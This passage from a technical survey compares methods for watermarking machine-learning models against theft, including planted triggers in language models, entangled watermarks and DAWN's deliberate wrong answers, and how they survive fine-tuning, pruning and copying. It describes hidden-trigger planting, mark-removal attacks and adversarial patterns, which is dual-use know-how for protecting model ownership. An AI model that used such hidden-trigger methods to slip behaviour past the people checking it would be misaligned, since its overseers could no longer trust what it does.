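Hu and colleagues got much worse results when they retested two early designs on CIFAR-10. They set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked models. After fine-tuning, the check detected only 20% of the models marked with unrelated images, as in the method of Adi and colleagues, and 5% of those marked with logos. The logos were useless after fine-tuning, since the check flagged models marked with them no more often than unmarked models.

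Hu and colleagues also prove that if triggers and ordinary inputs never overlap, some model can do the ordinary task as well as possible while carrying no information about the secret labels. A stolen model can therefore lose the watermark without doing worse on ordinary data, so fine-tuning on that data doesn't favor keeping it. The proof does not show that fine-tuning will remove the watermark.

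Making the triggers resemble ordinary inputs wasn't enough to preserve the watermark through fine-tuning. Another test used 250 ordinary images, each rotated and given a random label. The marked model learned 92% of these labels but matched only 16% after fine-tuning, compared with 9% for an unmarked model.

### The Digital Island hypothesis

Cui and colleagues suggest that a mark is safer in languages with relatively little text. Their Digital Island hypothesis is that people fine-tune and compress models mostly with data in major languages, so the parts of the model tied to other languages change less. For fine-tuning, they write it as

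E[⟨g, w_mixed⟩] ≪ E[⟨g, w_English⟩],

where g is the gradient, w is the embedding of a token from a code-mixed or English trigger, the angle brackets measure their overlap, and E is the average.

They say their survival results fit this statement but don't measure it directly. They test the gradients separately by fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model on Alpaca and recording the size of the gradient on each token's embedding, averaged over 40 batches.

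| Tokens | Average gradient | Compared with English triggers |
|---|---|---|
| English triggers | 0.072 | – |
| Code-mixed triggers | 0.0030 | 24 times smaller |
| Whole vocabulary | 0.00054 | 133 times smaller |
| Garbled triggers | 0.00021 | 343 times smaller |

The code-mixed tokens get much smaller gradients than the common English ones, but their gradients are still more than five times the vocabulary average.

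The test also covers a different part of the model from the one that holds the mark, because Cui and colleagues plant their triggers by editing later layers rather than the embeddings. Their fine-tuning attack uses LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and usually leaves the embeddings unchanged.

In their tests, code-mixed triggers survived retraining only modestly better than English phrases. When they fine-tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca, the success rate of their code-mixed triggers fell from 93.0% to 88.2%, while that of FPEdit's English phrases fell from 89.1% to 84.1%. Both lost about five points, despite the 24-fold difference in gradients. The gap was wider on a larger Qwen model, with losses of 12 and 17 points. The planting methods also differed, so even that gap may not be due to the language.

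The hypothesis also depends on the data the thief uses to fine-tune the stolen model. Fine-tuning on messages from Thai customers will produce much larger gradients in the parts of the model that handle Thai.

### Garbled triggers under pruning

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger while keeping the model and the planting method the same. After they pruned 40% of the weights, the success rates were:

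- 90.0% for code-mixed triggers
- 90.8% for natural English phrases
- 35.2% for garbled strings

Rarity did not determine survival, because the garbled strings would then have done best and the English phrases worst. Li and colleagues suggest that the strings' odd form makes it hard for the editing method to find the right place to store them. The strings' low figure may therefore be partly due to poor planting rather than damage from pruning. Garbled triggers were also hard to plant with FPEdit.

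How the owner plants a trigger can affect its survival far more than how rare the trigger is. The MCEdit method teaches the model several acceptable answers to each trigger, so the match can survive if one answer fails. For one trigger, the fourth answer accounted for nearly 40% of successes before the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight. Afterwards it never appeared, but the second answer's share had risen to over 40%. Accepting only one answer per trigger lowered success after pruning from 90.0% to 81.4%. However, accepting several answers gives an unrelated model more ways to match by chance.

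MCEdit can work with different editing tools. On a Qwen model with 40% of its weights pruned, one version kept 49.8% of its matches and another kept 100%.

Even the same method on the same Llama model can give very different results. The table compares MCEdit's success rates in the two code-mixing studies. The figures from Li and colleagues are for the version built on AlphaEdit.

| Change to the model | Li and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
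|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 56.0% | 84.9% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98.6% | 84.1% |
| Pruning 30% of weights | 100% | 61.4% |
| Pruning 40% of weights | 90.0% | 9.9% |

Fine-tuning looks like the main danger in one study and pruning in the other, although the papers share several researchers. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, since Cui and colleagues plant 132 triggers and accept only one answer to each. Their results also probably contain a copying error, because one baseline has identical scores on two models. In their tests every method, including their own, fell below 20% at 40% pruning.

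Testing the actual model is safer than relying on either set of figures. The owner can plant the triggers, prune and fine-tune the model in several ways, and check how many matches remain while it is still useful enough to be worth stealing.

### Why a copy may never learn the trigger

In model extraction, the watermark can reach the new model only through the answers that the thief collects. Suppose a thief sends 100,000 queries, and a trigger makes up one in a million of the inputs that the thief draws from. The expected number of times it appears among the thief's queries is

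100,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.1,

and the chance that it appears at all is about 9.5%. If the owner has 20 such triggers and needs eight matches, the chance that at least eight appear is about 0.03%. For a long random string the chance is practically zero.

If an exact watermark input appears in the thief's training data, one example can be enough for the copy to learn it, because the thief trains on it many times. In one test by Szyller and colleagues, a copy learned about 94% of the 27 deliberately wrong answers in a set of 100,000.

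A pattern that has to work on new inputs needs many more examples. In *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (NDSS 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied marks that people hide in data they contribute for training. Their method adds a pattern to some examples and divides them between two labels in a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 8. A model trained on the data should then reproduce that ratio on new inputs with the pattern. The method worked even when only 0.4% of the training examples carried the mark, a level at which earlier methods failed if the checker could see only the model's labels.

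In a set of 100,000 examples, 0.4% is 400, which is 4,000 times the 0.1 examples expected to contain the rare trigger. The study is about training data, not copied answers, so it gives only a rough idea of how often a thief would have to encounter a pattern.

In *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested both kinds of theft on the same watermarks. For retraining, they pruned and fine-tuned the model repeatedly until its accuracy fell by more than 5% or they had removed over 75% of the weights. For copying, they queried the model with its own training images, which didn't include the triggers. The table shows how much of each watermark remained on CIFAR-10.

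| Watermark | How it works | After retraining | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random smoothing | Trains the mark to withstand small changes in the weights | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| Entangled watermark | Makes triggers share features with normal images | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| Margin-based watermark | Keeps triggers far from the boundary between classes | 10.4% | 78.6% |
| MEA-Defender | Builds triggers by mixing images from two classes | 79.4% | 87.8% |
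| Hard images with correct labels | Teaches the model to recognise images that fool others | 87.4% | 88.0% |

The random smoothing watermark mostly survived retraining but almost vanished in the copy, while the margin-based watermark did the reverse. An owner who tests a watermark against only one kind of theft can therefore badly misjudge how it will hold up against the other. Li and colleagues say they didn't test copying a model through its answers, so although their code-mixed triggers survived pruning, we don't know whether they would survive that kind of copying.

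### Making triggers share features with normal data

An owner can help a watermark survive copying by changing the model's features so that the copy learns the secret response along with the ordinary task. Suppose a model computes 3a + 5b from two features, and b is zero in every ordinary input. A thief who queries the model with ordinary inputs can learn the 3 but not the 5, so the copy can't reproduce the answer to a trigger that consists only of b. The owner can fix this by making the secret response depend on a as well.

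*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye et al., AAAI 2026) proves a related result for simple linear models. If the answers the thief collects are orthogonal to the answers on the triggers (their cosine similarity is zero), the thief can't recover the trigger answers from the collected ones.

Jia and colleagues put the idea into practice in 2021 with Entangled Watermarks. The owner adds a pattern to images of one class and labels them as another. An extra term in the training loss pushes the network to represent the marked images much as it represents ordinary ones. Because the network uses the same features for both, a copy that learns to recognise ordinary images should also learn some of the secret response to marked ones.

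Published results for this method vary widely. Zhu and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 copies kept 40.8% of the mark, while Xiao and colleagues report over 99% for two other copying attacks with 25,000 queries. For the margin-based watermark, Zhu and colleagues report the higher figure, 78.6%, against 10% from Xiao and colleagues. The result depends on how the thief copies the model, which the owner can't control.

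A watermark that shares features with the model's ordinary task can make the model less accurate on that task. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.1 percentage points in accuracy for Entangled Watermarks and 17.7 for MEA-Defender. At 100 million queries a day, a loss of 3.1 points means about 3.1 million additional errors a day, while a separate trigger that ordinary queries activate one time in a million would cause 100.

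Zhu and colleagues use a deliberately crude watermark to show how errors on ordinary images help a mark spread to copies of a model. They gave unaltered images of one class the label of another and trained on them very often. In the extreme case, the model mislabelled every image of the first class, and copies inherited the mistake almost perfectly. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only about one point because that class was one of a hundred, but users who sent images from it always got a wrong answer.

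More sophisticated watermarks partly rely on the same effect. MEA-Defender mislabelled about 5% of its training images, and the thief in this test used those images as queries. When Zhu and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from the queries, the share of the mark that reached the copy fell from 87.8% to 30.4%. For the margin-based watermark, it fell from 78.6% to 53.4%.

Entangled Watermarks also make a model less secure. Without the owner's secret pattern, an attacker can search for a single pattern of up to 200 altered pixels that makes the model misclassify many images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the attack succeeded 2.4% of the time against unmarked models and 83.2% of the time against models with Entangled Watermarks.

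### Better ways to pass on the mark

Xiao and colleagues use images from many classes outside the model's task as triggers, rather than adding a pattern to ordinary images, and give them all one secret label. During fine-tuning, one extra loss term makes the model's representations of the triggers more similar to those of ordinary inputs. Another keeps the triggers' representations close together, so that a copy of the model is less likely to give them different labels.

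The triggers did not overlap with the thief's queries in classes or distributions. Across five image, text and audio tasks, copies gave the expected labels for 81% to 97% of the triggers, compared with 7% to 15% for unmarked models. These rates are slightly inflated because they also count a second label that the triggers tend to shift to together. On CIFAR-10, counting only the secret label lowers the rate from 94.0% to 91.3%.

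Increasing the similarity helped, but it doesn't fully explain why marks transfer. Without either extra term, the similarity score was 0.19 and 57% of the secret labels reached the copy. With only the similarity term, the score rose to 0.92 and the share to 92%. With only the clustering term, the score fell to 0.04, but the share still rose to 69%. So a copy can learn responses to inputs that its maker never sent, even when the owner hasn't made them more similar to ordinary data. The calculation with one trigger in a million gives the chance that the thief sees the trigger, which isn't quite the chance that the copy responds to it.

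The marked models lost 0.1 to 0.4 points of accuracy on four tasks and 2.7 on Imagenette. The method is designed to make the secret label appear for many kinds of off-topic image. A wrong label for such images does little harm, as with handwritten 1s sent to a photo classifier. Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack to remove marks after copying, and their own mark kept 65% to 89% of its expected labels under this attack.

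Zhu and colleagues further reduce the harm to users by making the watermark's secret answer the correct one. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce pictures that clearly belong to a class but that ordinary classifiers get wrong. They then train the owner's model to classify these pictures correctly. A user who accidentally activates the watermark with a similar picture still gets the right answer.

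A competitor's model might also classify these pictures correctly if it is good enough, so the owner keeps a control set of similar pictures that the marked model still gets wrong, and subtracts accuracy on the controls from accuracy on the triggers. Unmarked models scored between −1% and 0.2%. Copies scored 88% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on Imagenette. On Imagenette, the marked model was only 0.3 points less accurate than an unmarked one. Much of the copies' high score probably comes from how the owner trains the whole model. The training encourages similar outputs for slightly altered images and less extreme probabilities, which make the model's behaviour easier to copy.

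### Marking the queries that a thief sends

The owner can also use the thief's own queries as triggers instead of choosing triggers in advance. EmbMarker still chooses its trigger words in advance, but it picks moderately common ones that a thief's texts are likely to contain. *DAWN* uses the queries themselves, giving wrong answers to a small, secret selection of those each customer sends. A thief who trains on the answers unknowingly plants the watermark in the copy.

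For each query x, the service computes a keyed hash, a 256-bit number that nobody can predict without the secret key. It gives a wrong answer if

first 128 bits of hash(key, x) < r × 2¹²⁸,

where r is the share of queries to mark. The other 128 bits determine how the service shuffles the probabilities of the most likely classes. The same input always gets the same answer, so a thief can't find the marks by asking twice. Szyller and colleagues also propose treating nearly identical inputs alike, so that small changes to a picture seldom reveal a mark.

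To set r, the owner estimates how many queries a thief needs and how many wrong answers would prove copying. For CIFAR-10, Szyller and colleagues calculate that 109 wrong answers are enough even if the owner checks the records of a million customers. If the thief sends 100,000 queries, then

r = 109 / 100,000 = 0.109%.

Across six models, the rate ranged from 0.027% to 0.426%. Copies reproduced between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers, above the 50% needed for proof. Since each customer sends different queries, the wrong answers in the copy also identify the account the thief used.

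Honest customers get wrong answers at the same rate as thieves, because the service can't tell them apart. At 100 million queries a day, that is between 27,000 and 426,000 deliberate errors. The average loss of accuracy is tiny, but a customer whose photograph is affected can't fix the error by sending the photograph again. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but hardly for medical scans.

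A thief can spread the queries over several accounts, which leaves fewer wrong answers in each account's record. To get equally strong evidence against each account, the owner has to raise r in proportion to the number of accounts. For the model with the lowest rate, if the thief used 35 accounts, the owner would have to give wrong answers to about 0.95% of everyone's queries.

*DAWN* also leaves the original model unmarked, so it offers no protection if someone steals the weights. A thief with plenty of new, natural data can remove the mark by fine-tuning the copy or by copying it again. When the thief copies it again, the fresh inputs sent to the first copy are unlikely to include the ones with wrong answers, so the new model may never learn those answers.
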